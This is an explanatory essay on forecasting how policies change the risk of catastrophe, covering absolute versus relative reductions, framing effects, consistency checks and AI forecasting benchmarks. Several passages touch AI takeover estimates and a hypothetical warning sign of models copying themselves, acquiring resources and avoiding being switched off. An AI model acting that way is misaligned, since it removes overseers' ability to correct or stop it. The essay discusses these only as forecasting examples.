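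The experts' median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in a scenario in which a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%, but from 1.25%, the median for a different scenario in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus.

The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% but leaves out the 1.25%, so readers can easily subtract 0.4% from 1.5% by mistake. That gives a reduction of 1.1 percentage points, which is 73% of the raised risk or 92% of the increase due to AI. The correct figures, calculated earlier from the 1.25%, are 0.85 points, 68% and 89%. The error is small only because the two scenarios have similar medians.

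The abstract also describes 0.4% as "close to baseline". The risk is 0.1 percentage points above the unconditional 0.3%, which is close in absolute terms but a third higher in relative terms.

The 68% reduction is for three measures combined, although the institute's list of key findings mentions only protection against jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and the screening of DNA orders. The institute's fuller description adds that the law would require the most advanced models to be proprietary, so companies could not release them for the public to download. That requirement is much more contentious than screening DNA orders.

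The survey's baseline quickly went out of date. Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. Experts who stood by their conditional answers should then have raised their overall forecasts from 0.3% towards 1.5%. If safeguards remove the same share of the risk at both levels, they would remove up to five times as many percentage points at the higher one.

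Later evidence suggests that high test scores overstate the practical danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The models helped less than most respondents had predicted. Novices with only the internet also did worse than expected. The median forecaster predicted that 12% of them would succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did. A model can evidently match expert virologists on a written test (the 1.5% scenario) long before it enables half of non-experts to make a virus (the 1.25% scenario).

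#### An early workshop on AI policy

An earlier exercise estimated a policy's effect on an outcome other than catastrophe. In 2023 the online forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop on policies to reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, but each question received only five or six forecasts on average, so one person could easily change a median. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

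In one question about the effect of policies on AI hardware, experts estimated the probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. A developer counted as being at the forefront if it had trained a model with computing power within a factor of ten of that used to train the first transformative AI. The median estimates were 51% and 68%, presumably with and without the policies, respectively. That is a reduction of 17 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms, and it roughly halves the odds.

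How much the hardware policies reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous a crowded field is. Suppose the risk is 12% with more than ten leading developers and 4% otherwise. The policies would then lower the overall risk from 9.44% to 8.08%, a reduction of 1.36 percentage points, or 14%. This is smaller than the 25% relative reduction in the probability of a crowded field because the policies do not reduce the 4% risk that exists even in a less crowded field. If that risk were zero, the relative reduction in catastrophe risk would also be 25%.

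A policy's adoption can be evidence of danger, as in one workshop group's story of a lasting pause on AI. In the story, terrorists use a language model to gather and fabricate blackmail material on politicians in several countries, and governments act in response to the scandal.

### Forecasts for broad scenarios

Other forecasts concern a general level of effort rather than a particular policy. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered two scenarios up to September 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

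For each kind of risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming mitigations. For example, one expert on discrimination by AI systems gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm under business as usual, and 60 and 20 with mitigations. This expert therefore expected mitigations to lower the probability of severe harm by ten percentage points, or a third. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025.

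The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks. The reductions are approximate because they are calculated from the published means, some of which are rounded to whole percentages.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
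| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

Experts estimated that mitigations would reduce the risks from dangerous capabilities and from competition by about the same number of percentage points. The relative reduction is much larger for competition because its baseline is lower. Absolute reductions were larger for risks with higher baselines, and the study offers several possible reasons. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, governments and companies may already be working on them, or a high probability may have more room to fall. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

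These results are also hard to apply to any actual policy. The researchers deliberately kept the scenario short because they worried that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people on numbers that even experts would struggle to interpret. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different packages of measures, and they did not ask which measures would work. The reductions are better evidence of how much experts expect from moderate effort in general than of what any particular law would achieve.

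Adding the reductions across the 24 risks would also be a mistake, because the same disaster could count under more than one risk. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the resulting disaster could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If all 24 risks were independent and each had only a 5% probability of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71%. The researchers expect the risks to be correlated, which would probably make the true figure lower, but they did not estimate a joint probability. Without one, nobody can work out from the published averages how far mitigations would lower the chance of any AI catastrophe.

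Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, uses a much simpler set of scenarios to estimate the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. The estimate is 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive work on safety, and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. The difference is 68 percentage points, or 91% of the higher figure. The odds fall from 3 to 1 in favour of a takeover to about 13 to 1 against, a factor of 40. The problem with medians doesn't affect these conversions, because both probabilities come from one person.

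The reduction is so large partly because it is measured between two extremes. For someone who expects moderate political will, the relevant baseline is the risk in that world. If that risk were 40%, for example, strong cooperation would lower it by 33 percentage points, which is 83% of the risk. Political will also isn't a policy that a government can adopt, and the worlds that have it may differ in other ways. Rival powers might cooperate this closely only if they already trusted each other, or only after AI had caused a frightening accident.

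### Headlines and individual answers

The studies with several participants highlight very different figures. Williams and colleagues report a relative reduction in their abstract, which says participants believe six policies would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. That matches the median expert's estimate and slightly overstates the median superforecaster's. The corresponding absolute reductions, 2 and 0.3 percentage points, appear only in a table much later in the report.

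Their executive summary also mislabels relative reductions as relative risks. It gives the superforecasters' "median relative risk" as 15% for the hotline and 10% for the accident reviews. Relative risk is another name for the risk ratio, so this would mean that the policies remove 85% and 90% of the risk. The actual risk ratios are 0.85 and 0.9.

The biosecurity study emphasised levels of risk. Reporting levels is the most flexible choice because readers can calculate whichever measure they need, provided they know which levels to compare.

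The Delphi study's headline result is the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe, which fell from 18 under business as usual to five with mitigations. The drop in this count doesn't measure an absolute or relative reduction in probability, and it depends heavily on the threshold. A risk that fell from 10.5% to 9.5% would no longer be counted, but centralisation of power still is, even though its probability fell by more than a third. The researchers call 10% a descriptive reference level and note that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it.

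Only individual answers can show how a policy's effect varies with each person's baseline. The Delphi researchers have put all their data online, so anyone can calculate a reduction for each expert, but the biosecurity summary and the Metaculus report give group medians. The nuclear report charts each participant's forecast for the hotline and the accident reviews as an arrow from the old probability to the new one. The charts use a logarithmic scale, on which a fall from 10% to 5% looks as long as a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, so relative reductions are easy to compare by eye and absolute ones are very hard to compare.

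## Do people answer consistently when the framing changes?

If a person gives a baseline risk, a risk with the policy and a percentage reduction, any two of these numbers determine the third, so the answers can be checked for consistency. The cut in percentage points can replace the risk with the policy (p1), because subtracting it from the baseline gives p1. Suppose a forecaster puts the baseline at 2%, says that a policy "cuts the risk by 30%" and, when asked for the cut in percentage points, answers 5. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and each pair of them implies a different set of risks.

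| Answers taken as correct | What they imply |
|---|---|
| Baseline of 2%, cut of 30% | The policy removes 0.6 points and leaves a risk of 1.4% |
| Baseline of 2%, cut of 5 points | The risk with the policy is −3%, which is impossible |
| Cut of 30%, cut of 5 points | The baseline is about 16.7% |

The test can't show which answer to throw out. The forecaster may have said 5 points because it sounded modest, or may have said 2% while being as worried as someone who says 17%. Passing the test isn't evidence of accuracy either, since three consistent numbers can all be far from the truth.

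Rounding can make consistent people look inconsistent. If a forecaster rounds to whole percentages, a fall "from 2% to 1%" could be anything between no change at 1.5% and a fall from 2.5% to 0.5%, so it would fit any stated relative reduction from zero to 80%. The median skeptic's baseline of 0.12% would round to zero. Coarse scales also make forecasts less accurate, according to research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Mellers as saying that forecasts lose accuracy when people use words or too few categories, and reports Friedman's remark that precision helped especially with very rare events.

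Researchers can test for framing effects by asking the same people both versions of a question. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* did this with 36 questions about uncertain quantities, in a study of 1,147 participants. In one format, participants gave probabilities for outcomes set in advance. In the other, they gave the values that matched five set probabilities, from 5% to 95%. The study aimed to compare how well the formats measure forecasting skill, but the same design could also reveal contradictions between a person's answers. However, people who remember their first answer can calculate the second, which makes their judgement look more consistent than it is.

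The alternative is to give each version to different people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked some respondents for the probability of an event by a fixed date and asked others a question that fixed the probability instead. If the format made no difference, both sets of answers would fall on the same curve. This design removes the memory problem, but it can only compare groups. Group medians for relative and absolute reductions don't convert into each other, even when every individual is consistent.

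The nuclear, biosecurity and Delphi studies of policy effects can't show whether people answer consistently when the framing changes, because they collected probabilities. Absolute and relative reductions calculated from one person's probabilities are automatically consistent. The median nuclear expert's answers implied that a crisis hotline would reduce the risk by 25%, but the same expert might have given a different figure if asked directly for a percentage reduction. Evidence on how much framing matters has to come from two other tasks, stating the probability of a rare event and judging an effect that someone else has stated.

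### Stating small probabilities

The public's answers changed greatly with the question format in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute attached to its 2022 tournament. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. It then showed the same sample a list of ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

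| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The odds format and the examples were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The format may matter because people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are substantial, and "1 in X" for things like lotteries, where they are tiny. The examples may have taught respondents what small probabilities mean, or just given them small numbers to copy. An experiment could separate the effects of the format and the examples by randomly assigning people to percentages or odds, each with or without the examples.

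Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a later version of the exercise in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute had removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggested that these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 30 million" means something like "as unlikely as anything you've shown me" and is hardly an estimate.

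The same doubt applies to the percentages. Karger explained the original result by saying that people who want to give a small number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Karger's example was an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of it causing extinction at about 15%. Someone who means "possible but unlikely" may answer 15%, 2% or one in a million, depending on what the question brings to mind.

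If a policy removes a given share of the risk, lowering the baseline from 2% to 1 in 30 million makes the absolute reduction 600,000 times smaller. The relative reduction stays the same, however large the effect of the format, if the format changes the baseline and the risk with the policy by the same factor. That would be an advantage of relative reductions, but the public survey can't confirm it because it asked only about the risk itself.

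The relative reduction can also be misleading. A respondent who picks the lowest number on the list for the baseline can't pick a lower one for the risk with the policy, and so will appear to think that the policy does nothing. If a study asked for the baseline as a percentage and the residual risk as odds, the public's medians suggest that almost any policy would appear to remove nearly all the risk, since a fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million is a reduction of 99.9998%.

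#### Do experts have the same problem?

As of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. Both groups may be harder to sway than the public, since many of the experts had already thought about AI risk and superforecasters have long practice with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. A change of format that lowered the AI experts' answers by only a factor of ten would move their median for extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

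Experts and superforecasters were also given examples of a kind, because the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. These may have pulled people towards a few percent, just as the examples of lightning and presidents may have pulled the public towards one in millions, but they may also have been useful information. One participant also recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

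Comparing different surveys rarely shows whether framing affects answers, because a change of wording usually changes the event too. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, obtained a median of 5% in 2022, while the tournament experts' median was 3%. The AI Impacts question assumed that high-level machine intelligence already existed and asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction only as an example. The tournament asked about extinction by a date and made no such assumption. Because the questions differed in these ways, neither the gap between the medians nor their closeness shows whether framing matters.

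To find out which format gives better answers, researchers need to ask about events whose true probabilities they know. Karger described an experiment, led by the institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that does this for low and medium probabilities. For example, researchers can ask for the chance that a falling fridge or a bolt of lightning kills someone, vary the wording, and compare the answers with the real figures. Early results from only a few hundred people indicated that some methods produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether this finding would hold up.

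Even a clear result about fridges would not fully carry over to AI. Deaths from falling fridges are rare but have happened many times, so estimates of their probability can be checked against past frequency, which isn't possible for an AI catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, is more pessimistic and finds fundamental weaknesses in every existing method, including expert judgement, statistical forecasting, Delphi exercises and prediction markets. A better question format can prevent some mistakes but can't make up for forecasters' lack of knowledge.

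### Judging an effect that someone else has stated

Medical researchers have studied this second task for decades, because drug trials face the same choice of measures. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, covered 35 studies with 83 comparisons. It put the results on a common scale, the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of individual answers. A positive number in the table means the first measure named scored higher. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

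| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction vs absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

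A difference of 0.66 is fairly large. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative reduction would be more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute reduction. People understood the two measures about equally well, so the extra persuasion doesn't seem to come from better understanding. The evidence on perceived size is weaker, with a moderate central estimate and an interval that extends almost to zero.

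People understood the number needed to treat least and thought the effect was smaller when they saw it, though they found it about as persuasive as the absolute reduction. This is a reason to be cautious about describing an AI policy by the number of imagined worlds that would have to adopt it to prevent one catastrophe, even though that number is easy to calculate.

The persuasiveness results stayed the same when the reviewers used only the high-quality comparisons. The reviewers still rated the evidence as moderate overall, partly because the studies used stand-in measures such as stated preferences. No study measured what people did afterwards.

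Framing strongly affects people's answers when probabilities are small. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* summarises research in which clinicians were more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it reduced the risk of death "by 50%" than when told that it reduced the risk from 2% to 1%, or that it had to be given to 100 patients to prevent one early death. Giving people both probabilities seems to help. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review which found that people perceived an effect more accurately from the percentages with and without treatment than from a relative reduction, when they also knew the baseline risk.

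#### Valuing a share instead of a number

In experiments on saving lives, people respond to proportions even when they know the absolute numbers. This suggests that the effect of framing isn't only a matter of 50% sounding bigger than 1%, though that might be enough to explain the medical results.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 economics students to imagine themselves as officials choosing between government programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000, so they would save 41% of the first camp and 1.8% of the second. The students compared each refugee programme with a transport programme and a jobs programme, but never directly with the other refugee programme. The scale ran from −6 (strong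 preference against the refugee programme) to +6 (strong preference for it).

The small-camp programme scored 0.45 on average and the large-camp programme −0.20. The gap of 0.65 points is modest on a scale that wide, but if camp size made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Nearly all the students confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of lives. When then asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one and 42% had no preference.

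Few students mentioned the risks that could justify preferring the smaller camp. One mentioned riots, which scarce water might start in a large camp. Seven mentioned contagion, which might spread again more easily there, but several of them gave it as a reason to help the larger camp. A second study with 162 students described the aid in more detail. A water-purification plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, meeting 45% of the need in a small camp or 2% in a large one. The students again judged saving the same number of lives to be a greater benefit when fewer people were at risk.

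In a third study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. Respondents set a much higher number when the disease threatened more people. An official who applied this rule to AI would require a larger percentage-point cut in risk for the same money when the baseline risk was high. To that official, a cut of one percentage point would seem more valuable from a baseline of 2% than from 20%, although it prevents the same number of catastrophes on average.

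How sensitive people are to absolute numbers can depend on the framing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a separate experiment on how people perceive the death tolls of wars. When people saw deaths per war, the perceived size of the toll grew as the number of deaths to the power 0.32, so doubling the deaths made the toll seem about 25% larger. When they saw the same deaths as a daily rate, the power was 0.99, so doubling the deaths nearly doubled the perceived size.

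Baron (1997) found a similar pattern with money in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*. People were less willing to pay for government medical insurance against a disease when it had more incurable victims, even though the number of people who would be cured stayed the same. In a second experiment, participants decided how much of an imaginary government windfall to spend on reducing various risks. Their answers did not depend on whether they saw the reductions as percentages or as numbers of lives, although they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others. Baron's explanation is that people generally tend to confuse proportions with differences, as news reports do, and as children do with other pairs of quantities.

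Even researchers who understand the arithmetic have to choose between absolute and relative measures when they describe their results. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 started at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. After months of debate, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, for anyone who cares only about ratios, there was not much convergence.

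### From medical readers to AI forecasters

The medical results apply most directly to people who read forecasts. An official who hears that a policy "halves the risk of AI catastrophe" is much like a doctor who hears that a drug halves the risk of death. The official will probably find that wording more persuasive than "a reduction of 0.06 percentage points". Professional knowledge may not weaken the effect much, since Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers. But none of the studies it reviewed involved policy makers, and ministers with rival advisers may react differently from patients filling in a questionnaire.

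The results are much weaker evidence about the forecasts themselves, because respondents in the medical experiments react to an effect the researcher supplies, while a forecaster has to estimate the effect. Someone could be far too impressed by "50%" when reading it and still give the same estimate in either format when forecasting.

Some of the same habits could still distort the estimates. If Baron is right that people confuse proportions with differences, some forecasters will fail the three-number test by giving percentage points when asked for a percentage. A researcher who found many such answers could suspect that the forecasters had misunderstood the question, rather than held a strange view of the policy.

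A preference for round numbers could also affect people's answers. People asked for a percentage reduction may well say 10%, 25% or 50%. A skeptic with a baseline of 0.12% who is asked for the new probability might say 0.1% or 0.05%, the nearest round figures, which are reductions of 17% and 58%. The format would then determine which policy effects a forecaster could easily express, even if the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily check it.

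Karger left open whether judgements about policy are more stable than judgements about risk. Karger said people's beliefs about what to do might vary a lot with how they are asked, or not at all. If two groups' risk estimates differ tenfold but the groups agree about a liability law, the exact baseline risk may matter less than the effort spent eliciting it suggests.

### Checking the overall forecast

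Probability theory provides another test of consistency when people also give an unconditional forecast. That forecast must be the average of their forecasts with and without the policy, weighted by the chance of each case, so it must lie between the two. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% risk of catastrophe if a law passes, a 10% risk if it doesn't, and a 25% chance that it passes. The overall forecast should be 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 10%, which is 9%. If the forecaster says 12%, the answers are inconsistent whatever the law's chance of passing, because 12% is higher than the risk in either case. An answer of 7% would be consistent only if the law had a 75% chance of passing, rather than the stated 25%.

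A weaker check doesn't require an estimate of the risk without the event, because the chance of the event multiplied by the risk given the event can't exceed the overall risk. In the 2023 project, the skeptics gave roughly a 1% chance that a body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Karger recalled that their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if that happened.

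If these figures are one person's answers, the event has a 1% chance of happening and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does, so it contributes 0.01 percentage points to the overall risk of 0.1%. The remaining 0.09 points must come from the 99% of futures in which the event doesn't happen, so the risk in those futures is about 0.091%. The answers are consistent, and they show how a skeptic can take a warning sign seriously yet learn almost nothing from its absence. If the skeptic had given the event a 20% chance, it alone would have contributed 0.2 points, twice the stated total.

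The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament are harder to reconcile. In one survey, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. A single person who gave both answers could assign at most a 22.5% chance to such AI arriving by 2070, and only if they saw no risk without it. But the superforecasters already gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, which leaves very little probability for its arrival between 2050 and 2070.

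This doesn't prove that any superforecaster was inconsistent, because the figures are medians, which may come from different people, and the 1% may be rounded. If the true figure was 0.6%, the limit would rise to 37.5%. Researchers would have to run the check on each person's answers to find out.

The check also works only if people gave ordinary conditional forecasts, which include whatever the policy's adoption implies about the danger. Forecasters who follow instructions to count only causal effects can fail it without making a mistake. In the earlier example of a government that mostly acts when AI is high-risk, the policy had an even chance of adoption, and the conditional forecasts were 13.1% with it and 3.6% without it. These average about 8.4%, which is the correct overall forecast. The causal answers were 8% and 10%, which average 9% and so fail the check.

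The gap arises because the government usually adopts the policy when it would reduce the risk most, so the policy prevents more catastrophes than it would if adoption were random. A researcher who applied the weighted average to the causal answers would therefore wrongly judge a careful forecaster to be inconsistent. The overall forecast must still lie between the two causal answers, as long as the forecaster thinks the policy could never increase the risk.

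## Can AI models forecast policy effects consistently?

Researchers can ask an AI model each version of a question in a new session so that, unlike a person, it can't match its second answer to its first. They can also repeat each version many times to measure how much the model's answers vary between sessions when the wording stays the same. Only a difference larger than this variation is evidence of a framing effect. Repetition is cheap. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) collected 5,045 forecasts about simulated epidemics from 24 models for about $41.

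The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Policy effects are harder to forecast because they require estimating a probability under conditions that may never occur.

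### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard of AI forecasts, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in September 2026. It began with four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four answers.

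AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. On 10 September, the median probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with 0.3%, 2% and 5% from the institute's human experts.

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6%, which means the middle two answers were both between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was the exception. A policy that halved the risk would remove 0.75 percentage points by Opus 5's estimate and 3.75 by GPT-6 Astra's. That factor of five is much smaller than the factor of 167 between the two human groups in 2023. But the models' estimates are not independent, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and can find the same expert forecasts online.

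AIRO also measures how the estimated risk depends on progress in AI. Each model first forecasts the top score in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI ability. It then estimates the risk again, assuming that the top score will be at the 75th percentile of its forecast, a level it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this assumption raised the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. At the median baseline of 0.47%, the risk would rise to 0.67%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points.

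A factor makes sense here because it can summarise models with different baselines, whereas an average of the percentage-point increases would mostly reflect the models with higher baselines. The conversion to 0.2 points is approximate because the factor and the baseline each summarise four models.

The factor doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down. Going from 0.67% to 0.47% is a cut of 30%, not 42%. The 0.47% is also an unconditional forecast rather than the risk in a slow world, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. AIRO's launch white paper contains preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, which are closer to what a policymaker needs.

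### Conditional and causal questions

It is unclear how far to trust conditional forecasts from AI models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought current models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess how the models compared with the average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer within a few months.

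Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead about a policy's effect, since governments may adopt the policy because danger has already appeared. The experts suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the earlier example, AI was equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, and the policy removed a fifth of the risk in either case. A model could forecast the probability of catastrophe separately for each case, giving 18% without the policy and 14.4% with it if AI is high-risk, and 2% and 1.6% if it is low-risk. Averaging the two cases gives 10% without the policy and 8% with it. This matches the true reduction of 2 points, whereas simple conditional forecasts had shown an increase of 9.5 points.

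Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to consider but would only somewhat increase an AI's computing costs. The method works only if the list of factors includes everything that affects both the policy's adoption and the risk. Alexander writes that at least one company already tries something similar, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

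To find out, researchers need worlds whose history they can rerun. The institute uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game based on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to learn the true probability of an event, or change one thing to see its effect.

Lee and colleagues paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and played each one forward 1,000 times. They gave 24 models a written report on a game and asked for the probability of some later event, such as one civilisation having a higher score than another. Then they revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, for example that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change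 was often wrong, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals.

The models' root-mean-square error after learning the fact was about 35 percentage points. Forecasting from how often similar events happened in the other games would have given an error of about 25 points, and no model did better. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have been off by only about 12 points, so much of the models' error came from the starting probability rather than the update. Some of the error was unavoidable because the models saw a summary of each game rather than its full state. Most of them also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so AIRO's models, which can do their own research, may well do better.

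The models forecast rare events especially poorly. In a city-building simulation, Lee and colleagues picked out 940 questions on which the true probability was at most 5%. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' averages ranged from 5% to 30%. Part of this gap comes from how Lee and colleagues selected the questions, since any forecaster with limited information will tend to be too high on questions chosen because the true probability is low. More capable models overestimated by less, and the size of the error also depended on details of how the researchers asked. If a model overstates the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe tenfold but gets a policy's relative reduction right, its estimate of the absolute reduction will be ten times too large.

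*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI forecasters with access to the leading labs' code and research notes estimate the probability of specific disasters if development continues as planned. High estimates would trigger regulation. If the models overestimated rare events, a fixed probability threshold would trigger regulation too often, even if the models ranked the dangers correctly.

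#### Forecasts of what an intervention causes

Lee and colleagues also tested the models on a scenario much closer to a policy, a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people in which the government vaccinates 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21. The models forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60, and received the versions with and without vaccination in separate sessions. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a reference forecast that ignored the vaccine. On the version without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard textbook calculation based solely on the numbers in the report.

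These scores measure how well a model predicts infections under the policy, not how well it predicts the reduction. Suppose the vaccine would cut infections from 2,000 to 1,000, but a model forecasts 1,200 without it and 1,000 with it. The forecast with the vaccine is exactly right, but the implied reduction is 17% instead of 50%.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested how well models predict the effect itself. They took saved Freeciv games, made a single edit such as changing a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and ran the game with and without the edit. Eleven models predicted both outcomes. For effect size, a model would score 1 if it predicted every effect exactly and 0 if it always predicted no effect. All eleven scored below zero, worse than if they had always predicted no effect. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine of the others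 scored below −0.3. Random events in the game limit the achievable score to about 0.39, but they can't explain a negative score. Most models did predict the direction of effects better than chance.

The edits included placebos, which had little or no bearing on the outcome, but on the whole the models changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real edit. When the models got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions, depending on the model, were more than twice the true effect. Others were too small, so dividing every prediction by the same number would not fix the errors. Better information helped a great deal, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from −0.60 on its own to 0.13 with tools and a manual about the game.

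Freeciv is much simpler than the politics of AI, and the effects in this study were on quantities such as population and territory, not on the probability of a rare disaster. But both studies suggest that an AI model's forecast that a policy would lower the risk deserves more trust than its forecast that the policy would halve it.

Forecasts about AI may be even harder. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but might suddenly change course. They mention finance and epidemiology as examples, and AI progress could plausibly be another. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

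### Consistency checks

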